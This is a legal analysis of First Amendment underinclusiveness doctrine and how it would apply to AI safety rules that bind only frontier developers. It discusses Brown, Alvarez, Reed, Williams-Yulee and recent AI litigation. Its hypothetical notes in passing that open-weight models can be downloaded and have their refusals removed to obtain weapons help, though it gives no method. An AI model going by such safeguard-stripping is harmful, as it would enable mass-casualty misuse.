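# Underinclusive AI safety rules: free speech law when dangerous capabilities are already widely available

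## What must the government prove to restrict speech?

American courts check whether a law restricting speech is underinclusive, meaning that it fails to cover other speech or conduct that causes the harm the legislature wants to prevent. Courts treat a large gap in coverage as evidence against the law, and sometimes as reason enough to strike it down. AI safety rules are open to this objection because many of them bind only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, and do not cover other systems with similar abilities.

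Suppose a state orders frontier developers to make their chatbots refuse to help anyone build a biological weapon. A handful of companies comply, but someone who still wants help can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters), remove its refusals and run it in private. One of the covered companies sues under the First Amendment, arguing that the state has restricted its speech without protecting anybody. The strength of that argument depends on what the state must prove, which varies greatly with how the court classifies the law. If the court finds no restriction on speech at all, the gap left by open-weight models hardly matters, since legislatures may regulate ordinary commerce piecemeal.

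### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Courts first ask whether a law restricts speech based on its content. An ordinance against loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral because it treats a sermon and a sales pitch alike. An ordinance against loudspeakers carrying election messages is content-based because an officer has to listen to the words to know whether anyone has broken it. Courts are most hostile to a content-based law that also favors one viewpoint, such as one that permits praise of the mayor but forbids criticism.

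A law that restricts speech based on its content must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A few kinds of speech have traditionally fallen outside this protection, including incitement, fraud, true threats and speech integral to criminal conduct. Legislatures cannot add to the list merely because they judge some new kind of speech too harmful. For all other speech, courts presume a content-based law invalid and require the government to justify it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's restriction on selling violent video games to minors and said that the state must identify an "actual problem" in need of solving, and that restricting speech must be actually necessary to solve it.

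Preventing a mass-casualty attack would surely count as a compelling interest, but the rest of the test is harder to meet. The *Brown* majority added that a government has no compelling interest in each further percentage point of progress toward its goal. The government must also meet the "actual problem" requirement by showing evidence that the harm is real, and narrow tailoring requires the law to fit that harm. A law can fit badly by being overinclusive, meaning that it restricts speech that does not cause the harm, or by being underinclusive. The California statute was both. The state must also choose the least restrictive means, but only from among alternatives that are available and effective, so it need not choose a gentler measure that would not work.

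Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass. It applies to content-neutral laws and to laws that regulate something else but incidentally burden speech. The law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive option.

The two tests also treat uncertain evidence differently. In *Brown*, California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Citing *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television, it asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction, which was based on competing psychological studies. The Court refused because *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral rule. Under strict scrutiny, the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof is not enough. This may be the most important difference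 for AI rules, because evidence about what a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities is recent and incomplete. A legislature that could act on a reasonable forecast under intermediate scrutiny might lose under strict scrutiny on the same studies.

### The link to harm and the link to remedy

According to *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence* (Calvert and Bunker, 2013), *Brown* was the first free speech case in which the Supreme Court used the phrase "direct causal link". The state had to show a link between the speech and the injury, which meant showing that playing the games made children aggressive. A year later, four justices used the phrase to mean something else.

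*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) began in 2007, when Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a water district board in Claremont, California, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who had won the Congressional Medal of Honor. Both claims were false. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, punishable by up to a year in prison if the decoration was the Medal of Honor. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept his right to challenge the statute. Six of the nine justices agreed that it violated the First Amendment, but they disagreed about why. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four, the largest group to share the same reasoning but not a majority.

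Kennedy accepted that the government's interest in the integrity of the medal was beyond question, but he found no direct causal link between the restriction and the prevention of the injury. The government had appeared to concede that one isolated lie would not tarnish military honors, and its common-sense argument that false claims tend to dilute them did not meet its burden. Nor had it shown why public exposure would not work as well as prosecution. People thought Alvarez was a phony before the FBI began investigating, and once the lie came out he was ridiculed online and a fellow board member called on him to resign. The government replied that lost military records made some claims impossible to check. Kennedy answered that prosecutors would struggle with those same claims, so the statute would not help in the cases where public refutation failed.

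*Brown* thus demanded a link to harm, proof that the restricted speech causes the injury, and the *Alvarez* plurality demanded a link to remedy, proof that the restriction would prevent it. A state can prove one without the other. If careful trials showed that a chatbot covered by the weapons rule gives a novice real help toward making a pathogen, the link to harm would be strong. But suppose, using invented numbers, that a hundred people a year would seek such help from covered chatbots, and that ninety of them, when refused, would get equally good help from a downloadable model. The rule would keep at most ten people from getting help. If all hundred could switch easily, it would stop nobody, even though the evidence of the chatbot's dangers would be just as sound. Substitutes, meaning other sources of a restricted capability, therefore mainly threaten the link to remedy.

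The authority for requiring a link between the restriction and the remedy is somewhat uncertain. Only four justices signed the plurality opinion, and the page of *Brown* that Kennedy cited for the requirement concerned a link between games and harm. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, also voted against the statute, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because he thought restricting false statements about easily checked facts was less likely to suppress valuable ideas. Still, a majority in *Brown* had required that a restriction be actually necessary to solve a problem, and a restriction that does nothing to solve the problem can hardly be necessary. Breyer also considered how far a law will tend to achieve its objectives. Some inquiry into whether the law works therefore has wider support than the vote count suggests, though the demand for a *direct* causal link rests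 on only four votes.

Another difficulty is how much proof the link requires. Calvert and Bunker see problems in applying *Brown*'s empirical standard to an intangible injury such as damage to a medal's reputation. An AI weapons rule would avoid this problem because deaths and illnesses can be counted. But the state wants to act before an attack happens, so its evidence has to come from tests and forecasts instead of a record of injuries.

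### Pretext and failure to advance the purpose

Underinclusiveness, a gap in what a law restricts, can be evidence of two different faults. The Supreme Court described them in *Williams-Yulee v. The Florida Bar* (2015), a challenge to a Florida rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. Chief Justice John Roberts conceded that it is somewhat counterintuitive to attack a law for restricting too little speech, but explained why courts sometimes accept the attack.

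One fault is pretext, a stated purpose that hides the real one. Roberts illustrated this with *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993), in which a city banned ritual animal sacrifice in the name of public health and animal welfare but allowed much other conduct that harmed both. This suggested that the city's real target was the religion. The other fault is that the law does not advance its purpose, even if that purpose is sincere. Roberts cited *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), in which a state had barred newspapers from publishing the names of juvenile defendants but let electronic media broadcast them. Even if the legislature had nothing against newspapers, the ban did little for a young defendant whose name was on the radio.

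The example of the weapons rule and the downloadable model looks much more like the newspaper case. Evidence of pretext would be different, such as an exemption that fit one favored company or a record of legislators complaining about a chatbot's politics. A state can answer a charge of pretext by giving a believable reason for drawing the line where it did, such as cost or a decision to start with the most capable systems. That reason does little to answer a charge of futility, because a legislature can act in good faith and still pass a law that doesn't work. To answer that charge, the state needs facts about what the substitutes can do and who would use them.

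A gap in a law's coverage does not automatically prove either fault. Roberts called underinclusiveness a "red flag" but denied that the First Amendment contains any freestanding limit on it. Even under strict scrutiny, a state may address its most pressing concerns first and leave the rest for later. In *Underinclusivity and the First Amendment*, Clay Calvert describes this as a legislative right to nibble at problems, but adds that a statute that does too little to ease the harm can be struck down for failing to advance its own purpose. He also calls the doctrine slippery, which is fair because *Williams-Yulee* provides no way to measure how much a statute must do.

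### Which test an AI rule would face

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a safety rule for AI models restricts speech or, if it does, which level of scrutiny applies. Two arguments from 2024 cover much of the dispute.

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, defends the constitutionality of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor later vetoed. It argues that model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output, are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them or can read them. It makes a similar argument about outputs, since developers build these systems to produce practically any statement, including many that neither the company nor the user believes or has even thought of. ChatGPT, for example, can describe the mating behavior of the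 western corn rootworm, a subject its engineers probably know little about. The paper treats a general model as a tool for expression, and tools get weaker protection than speech. On this view, a law forbidding models to criticize the government would still be unconstitutional, but a rule against dangerous capabilities would face intermediate scrutiny at most and should pass, because it regulates what a model does rather than what it expresses. The paper also argues that even if outputs count as speech, help with mass-casualty weapons probably belongs with speech integral to crime or speech that materially assists terrorists, which the Supreme Court has long allowed governments to restrict.

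Michel Paradis answered them the following month in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). His argument depends on distinguishing a system's algorithms from its weights. The algorithms are instructions, and courts have commonly applied intermediate scrutiny to limits on distributing instructions. He argues that a language model's weights are data that encode a body of human speech, and that people exercise judgment in choosing and weighting that material. He drew on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expressive even when algorithms carry it out. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would behave quite differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He compares the unreadable weights to the etchings on a compact disc, which are also unreadable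 until a machine decodes them. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

The disc analogy is weaker than it looks because a disc plays back the recording someone put on it, while Paradis himself grants that a language model abstracts its sources far more and generally conveys no discrete message. The opposing argument also has a weakness, since a text model's output has its effect when people read and understand it, which makes a rule against weapons instructions hard to describe without mentioning content. Still, the two sides are closer on the rule imagined above than their titles suggest. Paradis accepts that laws against AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs, or for murder-for-hire, would have support in existing doctrine. His objection is strongest against rules that restrict the release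 of model weights.

A newer decision makes it riskier for a state to defend a speech restriction by calling it a regulation of conduct. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to talk therapy. SCOTUSblog reported that the Court voted 8–1 to send the case back for strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail. In his opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted in *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch rejects the idea that a law regulating the content of speech escapes rigorous review because most of what it covers is conduct. On that reasoning, a state could not defend a limit on chatbot answers just by placing it inside a broader product-safety statute. But Chiles was a person expressing her own views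 to a client, and her case leaves open whether a model's answers are anybody's speech.

Lower courts have started to review AI laws in a different kind of speech case, one about compelled disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, including its sources, its size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused a preliminary injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. At that stage xAI had to show that it was likely to win, a burden the judge called heavy, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency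 Law* (2026).

Bernal treated strict scrutiny as the default for a law compelling public disclosures, with an exception for commercial speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. He found that AB 2013 probably fell within the exception because the summaries help customers compare models on the market. He then had to choose between two tests that are easier for the state to meet. The *Zauderer* (1985) test lets the state require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome. Bernal did not apply it because the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside misleading advertising. He instead applied the form of intermediate scrutiny from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.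 He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

The ruling does not directly address a duty to block dangerous answers, which would limit what a model gives its users rather than only inform them about it. It is more useful for predicting how courts will treat laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments, though the signs are mixed. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe two earlier cases in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to laws that imposed reporting duties. One law required social media companies to report on how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation, and the other required online services to give opinions on the risks their products pose to children. A required judgment about catastrophic risk is more like those reports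 than a list of datasets is.

xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, whose page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) tracks the case, filed a brief in July arguing for a relaxed standard wherever a law promotes the flow of accurate information about commercial products. On November 18, 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and as of November 28 the court had published no ruling, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

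## Why did the laws on violent video games and road signs fail?

The Supreme Court's harshest criticism of gaps in speech laws comes from two cases with fairly modest stakes. In 2011 it called a California law on violent video games "wildly underinclusive", and in 2015 it called an Arizona town's sign code "hopelessly underinclusive". An AI developer challenging a safety rule that did not cover other sources of the same danger would quote both phrases. Whether they would help depends on whether the Court objected to the gaps themselves or to the governments' failure to explain them.

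### California's law and the evidence behind it

California assemblyman Leland Yee first proposed restricting violent games in 2004 (Calvert, Bunker and Bissell, 2012, *Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court*). His bill became law in 2005, and he told the public that many studies had shown the games harmed children. The Act prohibited selling or renting a violent video game to a minor, required a large "18" on the packaging and set a fine of up to $1,000. It covered games that let the player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being, but only if the game as a whole appealed to a deviant or morbid interest of minors, violated community standards for what is suitable for minors, and had no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them.

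Lawmakers modeled that definition on a New York law about selling sexual material to minors, which the Supreme Court had upheld in 1968 under a lenient standard. Trade groups for the games industry sued before California could enforce the Act and won in two lower courts. The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled for them, 7–2, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, said that the obscenity exception covers only sexual conduct, not violence. He added that the country has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, and gave the example of Hansel and Gretel baking their captor in an oven. The Act therefore had to pass strict scrutiny.

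California had conceded the lack of a direct causal link and did not get the deference that *Turner* allows, so uncertainty in the evidence counted against it. Justice Stephen Breyer, who would have upheld the Act, said he could not tell which side's studies were right. Justice Samuel Alito was not sure whether games differ from other media in a way that matters to the Constitution. Scalia answered in a footnote that if they were unsure, the state had plainly failed strict scrutiny. On this view, a judge who cannot decide what the evidence shows has to rule against the restriction.

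The evidence came mainly from Craig Anderson, a psychologist at Iowa State University. His work had already failed to persuade a federal appeals court in 2001, in a case about an Indianapolis ordinance on arcade games. Calvert and colleagues note that the court found no sign that games had ever caused anyone to commit a violent act, as opposed to feeling aggressive, or that the games' interactivity, rather than their violent images, caused those feelings. Scalia similarly objected that nearly all the research showed correlation instead of causation, and that the effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after playing. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore", and Scalia wrote that preventing this is not a compelling state interest.

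The complaint about correlation was not entirely fair. Some of the research that Breyer collected came from experiments in which psychologists randomly assigned people to violent or nonviolent games, which is the standard way to establish a cause. But a laboratory experiment can usually establish only a brief change in mood or behavior, and California was worried about children becoming violent in real life. According to Calvert and colleagues, under *Brown*, researchers must not only prove a cause but also meet a separate requirement to measure something close to the harm that the legislature is trying to prevent.

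### Equal effects from cartoons

The most damaging evidence came from California's own expert, Anderson. He had testified in a similar lawsuit that the effects of violent games were "about the same" in size as those of violence on television. He also acknowledged that researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny or Road Runner cartoons, played *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game rated for everyone, or even looked at a picture of a gun.

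These admissions weakened California's case in two ways. First, an effect that a child also gets from a Road Runner cartoon is probably not a serious social problem. Second, even if the effect was serious, the law did not restrict cartoons, games for young children or pictures of guns, so children would still get it from those sources. California could not rely on the argument that small effects add up to serious harm, because the same argument applied to Saturday morning television, which the state was not restricting either.

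California could have justified singling out video games by proving that they did more harm than other media. Calvert and colleagues list this among the standards that *Brown* set for social science evidence, which must show a distinct difference between the effects of the restricted speech and those of similar, unrestricted speech. California argued that games were special because the player takes part in the violence and decides how it turns out. Scalia replied that readers had been making such decisions in choose-your-own-adventure books since at least 1969, and he thought participation was more a matter of degree than of kind.

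*Freedom of Speech*, the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2011 comment on the case, agrees with the result but criticizes the Court for giving too little thought to interactivity. It argues that the opinion doesn't adequately explain why the First Amendment protects Pong but not table tennis. That criticism is reasonable, but it mostly concerns whether playing a game is speech. Once a court has decided that games are speech, interactivity helps the state only if it makes games more harmful, and Anderson's testimony suggested that it did not.

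### The parental exception and footnote 9

Scalia also found a gap in how the Act treated video games themselves. It allowed a child's parent, grandparent, aunt, uncle or guardian to supply the game. California was willing, he wrote, to leave "this dangerous, mind-altering material" with children as long as one relative approved, and nobody had to check that the adult was a relative. He added, "That is not how one addresses a serious social problem." In his view, this made it irrelevant whether games were worse than other portrayals of violence, since California itself had not treated them as very dangerous. The objection comes close to the *Alvarez* plurality's demand, a year later, for a link between a restriction and the harm it is meant to prevent, because a restriction that a child can avoid by asking an aunt may not prevent much harm.

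This was hard on California because the exception also made the law less restrictive, which normally counts in a state's favor. Breyer argued that a state may protect children through a default rule that parents can override, and that such a rule is not fatally underinclusive when the state wants both to protect children and to support parents. The majority responded by testing each aim separately, and Scalia refused to let the law's strength on one aim make up for its weakness on the other. The Act was underinclusive as a way of protecting children, because relatives could override it, and overinclusive as a way of helping parents, because it also restricted children whose parents thought the games were harmless.

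The lack of checking was an important part of the problem. An AI rule could also contain an exception, such as one that let vetted biologists get answers that chatbots refuse to give everyone else. But the state would then know who was using the exception and would have a reason to think them less dangerous.

California's case for helping parents was also weaker because the games industry already rated its products by age and encouraged shops not to sell mature titles to children. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2009 that the industry was doing better than the film and music businesses at keeping such products from minors. Breyer pointed out that 20 percent of those under 17 could still buy games rated "M" for mature. Scalia answered in footnote 9 that some gap in compliance is unavoidable, citing a 2005 study which suggested that about 18 percent of retailers still sold alcohol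 to minors, although this had long been illegal. He said in this context that the government has no compelling interest in each further percentage point of progress.

One figure counts young buyers and the other counts shops, but the comparison still suggests that a legal ban might have done little better than the voluntary system. Breyer, however, noted that nearly 70 percent of unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds could buy M-rated games when California passed its law, and that almost 50 percent still could at one large national chain in 2009. Alito added that the industry had adopted its ratings under threat of federal regulation, a threat that the Court's decision might remove.

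Footnote 9 helps anyone challenging a rule with a small benefit, but Scalia did not explain how to tell a marginal gain from a substantial one. He was discussing sales of an entertainment product, where one percentage point hardly matters. Cutting the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by a percentage point would matter a great deal, and he probably did not mean to suggest otherwise.

### Alito's caution and Breyer's deference

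The separate opinions in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011), reproduced by Justia, contain some arguments that a future state could use, though the majority rejected or ignored them. Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the Act because he found it too vague. He objected that the legislature had not defined "deviant" or "morbid", that Americans have no settled norms about which violent stories suit children, and that the Act treated small children and 17-year-olds alike. He would have decided the case on vagueness alone and left open whether a better-drafted law could survive.

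He also thought the majority had been too quick to assume that a new technology is like the old ones. He wrote that judges should try to understand it, and should remember that some of its effects will become apparent only with time and that legislators may be better placed to assess them. He compared reading about Raskolnikov's murder of the pawnbroker in *Crime and Punishment* with playing a game in which the player sees the victim in three dimensions, decides to kill her, swings the axe and hears it land. He suggested that the two experiences would differ for most people.

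Alito also warned that the majority might be demanding evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable". Calvert and colleagues think he had a point. So many things influence a child that researchers struggle to isolate one, and a university ethics board would be unlikely to approve an experiment that might harm children. The problem is worse for researchers studying AI and weapons, who cannot give volunteers a chatbot to test whether it leads anyone to release a pathogen. But only Roberts joined Alito's opinion, and five justices had just adopted the standard it questioned. A state could cite the opinion in a future case, but it still has to meet the majority's standard.

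Breyer would have upheld the Act. He also applied strict scrutiny, but said he would not do so mechanically, and he weighed the burden on speech against the likely benefit. He thought the burden was small because adults could buy any game they liked and a child needed only a willing parent. For evidence of harm, he cited laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies that followed children over time and an analysis that pooled earlier research. He cited a 2007 book, co-written by Anderson, for three studies that found larger effects from games than from television, the comparison on which California had lost. Several associations of doctors and psychologists had also warned that interactive violence might be worse for children than violence they watch.

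Breyer conceded that experts disagreed and that he lacked the training to say who was right, so he deferred to the professional associations and the legislature. The majority replied that most of his research was outside the record, meaning the parties had never put it before the courts. A state that wants to show one source of harm is worse than another therefore needs to put that comparison in evidence from the start.

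Breyer's dissent cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which, as he read it, the Court applied strict scrutiny and still deferred to the government's judgment about national security. That precedent could matter more to an AI weapons rule than it did to video games, but the judgment in *Holder* was the federal government's, and a state might not get the same deference. Justice Clarence Thomas, the other dissenter, relied on history instead of psychology, arguing that the founding generation would not have understood freedom of speech to include a right to speak to children without going through their parents.

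### Gilbert's sign code

Thomas wrote the majority opinion in the other case, which involved a church with no building of its own. Good News Community Church held its Sunday services in schools and other places in and around Gilbert, Arizona. Members put out 15 to 20 signs early each Saturday to tell people where to go, and collected them around midday on Sunday. The town cited the church twice for leaving signs up too long, and officials confiscated one sign. When the pastor, Clyde Reed, tried to reach an accommodation, the manager who enforced the town's sign code promised "no leniency".

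Gilbert required a permit for outdoor signs but exempted 23 categories, each with its own conditions. Three of those categories mattered in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015).

| | Ideological signs | Political signs | Temporary directional signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Communicating a message or idea | Influencing an election | Directing people to an event held by a church or other nonprofit |
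| Largest size | 20 square feet | 16 square feet on residential property, 32 on most other land | 6 square feet |
| Time allowed | No limit | From 60 days before the primary to 15 days after the general election | From 12 hours before the event to 1 hour after |
| Number on one property | No limit | No limit | 4 |

The church could not put up signs for a 9 a.m. Sunday service until 9 p.m. on Saturday. Someone across the road could leave a campaign sign up for at least 75 days. They could also put up a sign about the meaning of life with no time limit, and it could be more than three times the size of the church's signs.

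All nine justices agreed that the code violated the First Amendment. Thomas, writing for six of them, held that it was content-based because the limits on a sign depended on its message. The lower courts had called the code neutral, partly because the town did not object to anyone's message. Thomas answered that a harmless motive cannot make a content-based law neutral, since later officials could use it against speech they dislike. He added that a law favoring some speakers over others also faces strict scrutiny if that preference reflects a preference about content. This could matter to AI rules that bind only certain developers, though choosing companies by how much computing power they use does not obviously reflect a view about the content of their models' output.

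Gilbert said its distinctions served two interests, the town's appearance and traffic safety. Thomas assumed both were compelling but found that the code still failed. Directional signs were no uglier than the others, yet the town restricted them tightly while allowing any number of larger ideological signs. Gilbert also gave no reason to think that directional signs were more dangerous to traffic. If anything, Thomas thought, a sharply worded ideological sign was more likely to distract a driver than a sign giving directions to a church.

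Thomas's description of the burden of proof may be more important than the adjective "hopelessly". The town of Gilbert had to show that its *differentiation* between directional signs and other signs served a compelling interest. Nobody disputed that signs in general clutter the streets and distract drivers, but proving that was not enough. Similarly, a state defending an AI rule under strict scrutiny would need a reason for treating the covered models differently from the models it left out. Evidence that the covered models are dangerous would not be enough by itself.

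Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Breyer and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, agreed that the code was invalid but saw no need to decide whether strict scrutiny applied. She wrote that the town's distinctions could not pass "strict scrutiny, or intermediate scrutiny, or even the laugh test". Gilbert gave no reason for the limit of four signs. Its lawyer's best defense of the size limit was that directional signs needed to be smaller because they guided travelers along a route, but Kagan could not see why a smaller sign would help anyone find the way.

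Justice Kagan's opinion shows that underinclusiveness can still defeat a law under intermediate scrutiny. But she faulted Gilbert's code for lacking "any sensible basis" for its distinctions, which is not a demanding standard. A legislature that regulated the most capable AI systems first, because it believed they were the most dangerous, would already have a better answer than Gilbert did.

Kagan worried mainly about reasonable laws, such as the many town ordinances that restrict signs but exempt those warning of a hidden driveway or marking a historic site. She expected the majority's approach to eliminate most of these exemptions. Breyer raised the same concern about ordinary regulation, much of which depends on content, such as rules on prescription drug labels and on signs telling visitors to wash their hands after leaving a petting zoo. Thomas replied that towns could still regulate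 the size, lighting and materials of signs without regard to content. He added that an ordinance narrowly tailored to safety, such as one covering hazard warnings and street numbers, might well survive strict scrutiny.

### Is a gap fatal by itself?

California and Gilbert lost essentially because neither could explain why the speech it restricted was worse than the speech it left alone. California argued that video games were worse because they are interactive, but its expert's testimony suggested otherwise. Gilbert had no real explanation, and the signs it favored were bigger and stayed up longer than the ones it restricted, so they were probably the greater nuisance by the town's own standards.

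In *Brown*, Scalia wrote that the Act's underinclusiveness was "alone enough to defeat it", but it remains unclear how literally the Court meant this. Taken literally, it means that a large enough gap invalidates a law whatever else the state can prove. Some later decisions seem to encourage that reading. In *Statutory Underinclusivity and Social Media Platforms*, Calvert (2026) cites two federal rulings that blocked social media laws, *NetChoice v. Griffin* and *NetChoice v. Murrill*, as new support for his warning about laws that do too little.

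Scalia's next sentences suggest a narrower reading. He wrote that underinclusiveness raises serious doubts about whether the government is really pursuing its stated interest or is instead disfavoring a particular speaker or viewpoint. He then complained that California had singled out game sellers, compared with booksellers, cartoonists and movie producers, and "has given no persuasive reason why." If underinclusiveness alone had been enough to defeat the law, there would have been little point in mentioning that California lacked a persuasive reason. The official summary printed with the opinion keeps the passage about doubts and omits "alone enough", although such summaries have no legal force. In *Williams-Yulee*, the Court also quoted *Brown* on the doubts about motive when it denied that the First Amendment contains a freestanding limit on underinclusiveness.

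Suspicion of motive cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it played almost no part in *Reed*. The town's history would have supported some suspicion, since when the lawsuit began, the code applied specifically to signs for religious assemblies and allowed them for only two hours before a service. Thomas mentioned this in a footnote but did not rely on it. He reasoned that Gilbert could not claim strict limits on directional signs were *necessary* for a beautiful town while it allowed unlimited numbers of other signs that caused the same problem. The *Harvard Law Review* comment interprets *Brown* similarly, treating the equal effects of television and pictures of guns as part of California's failure to show that restricting games was necessary.

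*Brown* is most plausibly read as holding that the gap in California's law was enough to defeat it, so a lower court should not dismiss that statement as an aside. But the gap was enough because California could not explain it. An unexplained gap that large suggests that the state either has another motive or does not need the restriction. Neither *Brown* nor *Reed* involved a government with good evidence that the source it restricted was more dangerous than the ones it left alone.

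Such evidence would not always be enough. Scalia's objection to the parental exception would have applied even if every study had shown that games were far worse than cartoons. A state that proved frontier models to be uniquely dangerous could face the same objection if its rule let anyone unlock the forbidden answers by ticking a box saying they were a scientist.

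## Why did the laws on judges' fundraising, TikTok and pornography sites survive?

Seven weeks before it struck down Gilbert's sign code, the Supreme Court upheld a restriction on judges' fundraising under strict scrutiny, even though that restriction also had gaps. In 2025 it rejected similar objections to two more laws, one that required TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or lose the American market and one that made pornography sites check their visitors' ages. A state defending an AI safety rule would cite all three decisions. But the Court decided the two 2025 cases under intermediate scrutiny, so a state facing strict scrutiny could not safely rely on all of their reasoning.

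### Florida's ban on asking for money

Four justices of the Florida Supreme Court resigned in the early 1970s after corruption scandals, and the court adopted a new code of conduct for judges. The code now forbids judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, but they may set up committees to ask for them. Most states that elect judges have a similar rule.

Lanell Williams-Yulee, a lawyer who ran for county judge in the Tampa area in 2009, mailed voters a letter asking for contributions of $25 to $500 and posted it on her website. After she lost the primary to the sitting judge, the Florida Bar filed a complaint against her. The state's supreme court ordered a public reprimand and made her pay $1,860 in costs. She took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled against her 5–4 in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015).

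Both sides agreed that the rule restricted speech because of its content, and Chief Justice Roberts applied strict scrutiny. He found a compelling interest in public confidence in judges' integrity. He called the link between the rule and that interest "intuitive", since people may doubt the fairness of a judge who came to office by asking for favors. He admitted that public confidence is hard to define or to prove with documents. In *Alvarez*, the government had made a similarly intuitive argument about military medals, and four justices had found it insufficient.

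Yulee accepted that the interest was compelling but argued that Florida allowed other practices that damaged it just as much. A candidate's committee could ask the same lawyer for the same money. The candidate could then find out who had given and write a thank-you note, so the donor would know the candidate was aware of the gift.

Roberts answered that it matters who is asking, and gave the example of a Girl Scout selling cookies outside a grocery store. A lawyer who gets a fundraising letter signed by a candidate knows that the candidate may one day decide the lawyer's case. The lawyer feels pressure to give, and the public suspects that the candidate will remember who refused. A committee's letter might be similar in substance, but Florida had reasonably concluded that a personal request created "a categorically different and more severe risk" to public confidence.

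He conceded that thank-you notes might make actual bias more likely ("Maybe so"), but said that the request for money affected the state's interest most directly. He also gave Florida credit for allowing notes and committees out of respect for the speech rights of candidates and their contributors. Scalia had done almost the opposite in *Brown*, taking California's exception for parents as a sign that the state did not think the problem very serious.

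### Comparable harm and *Burson v. Freeman*

Roberts's general rules on gaps favor the government, which need not address every part of a problem "in one fell swoop". But a gap does cause constitutional trouble under *Williams-Yulee* when the state regulates one aspect of a problem and leaves alone another that affects its stated interest "in a comparable way". A challenger therefore has to look for comparable harm that the law leaves unregulated.

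This explains fairly well why California and Gilbert lost, since neither could show that the speech it restricted was worse than the speech it left alone. But Florida had a plausible reason to think that a committee's request did less damage than a candidate's. So under strict scrutiny, an AI developer would gain little by proving only that unregulated open-weight models exist. It would have to show that those models give would-be attackers help similar in kind and quality to the help the rule restricts.

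Roberts relied mainly on *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), in which the Court upheld a state's restriction on political solicitation around polling places. The law survived strict scrutiny even though the state had not restricted charitable or commercial solicitation there. Only a plurality joined the lead opinion in *Burson*, but Roberts repeated several of its propositions in the relevant parts of his own opinion, which five justices joined. Two of these are that a law must be narrowly tailored but need not be "perfectly tailored", and that states do not have to "regulate for problems that do not exist".

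Roberts used the point about nonexistent problems to answer Justice Scalia, who had complained in dissent that Florida let candidates ask lawyers for personal gifts and loans. Florida law already treated a gift or loan as a campaign contribution if the donor meant to influence an election. Roberts added that Scalia had given no reason to believe that judicial candidates habitually asked for loans or football tickets. The same argument would let a state leave an AI system unregulated if it could theoretically help an attacker but no attacker would bother to use it. The argument would give much weaker support to a state that left a popular downloadable model unregulated.

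The exchange also leaves it somewhat unclear who must prove what. In *Reed*, the town had to justify treating directional signs differently from other signs. In *Williams-Yulee*, the majority faulted the dissent for failing to show that the unregulated problem was real. The two cases are consistent if the challenger must first identify a real source of similar harm and the government must then explain why it did not regulate that source. An AI developer could probably meet its part of the burden by testing open-weight models and submitting the results as evidence.

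Roberts also praised Florida's rule for containing "zero exceptions" to its ban on personal solicitation. That was true of the ban as he described it, but someone who called it a ban on raising money for judicial campaigns would count the committees as a large exception. The parties to an AI case would have the same argument. The state would say that its rule covers every frontier model without exception, and the developer would say that the state had restricted weapons instructions with an exception for people who download them. Roberts could accept Florida's description because he had already decided that personal requests were worse, so his remark about exceptions adds little to his finding on comparable harm.

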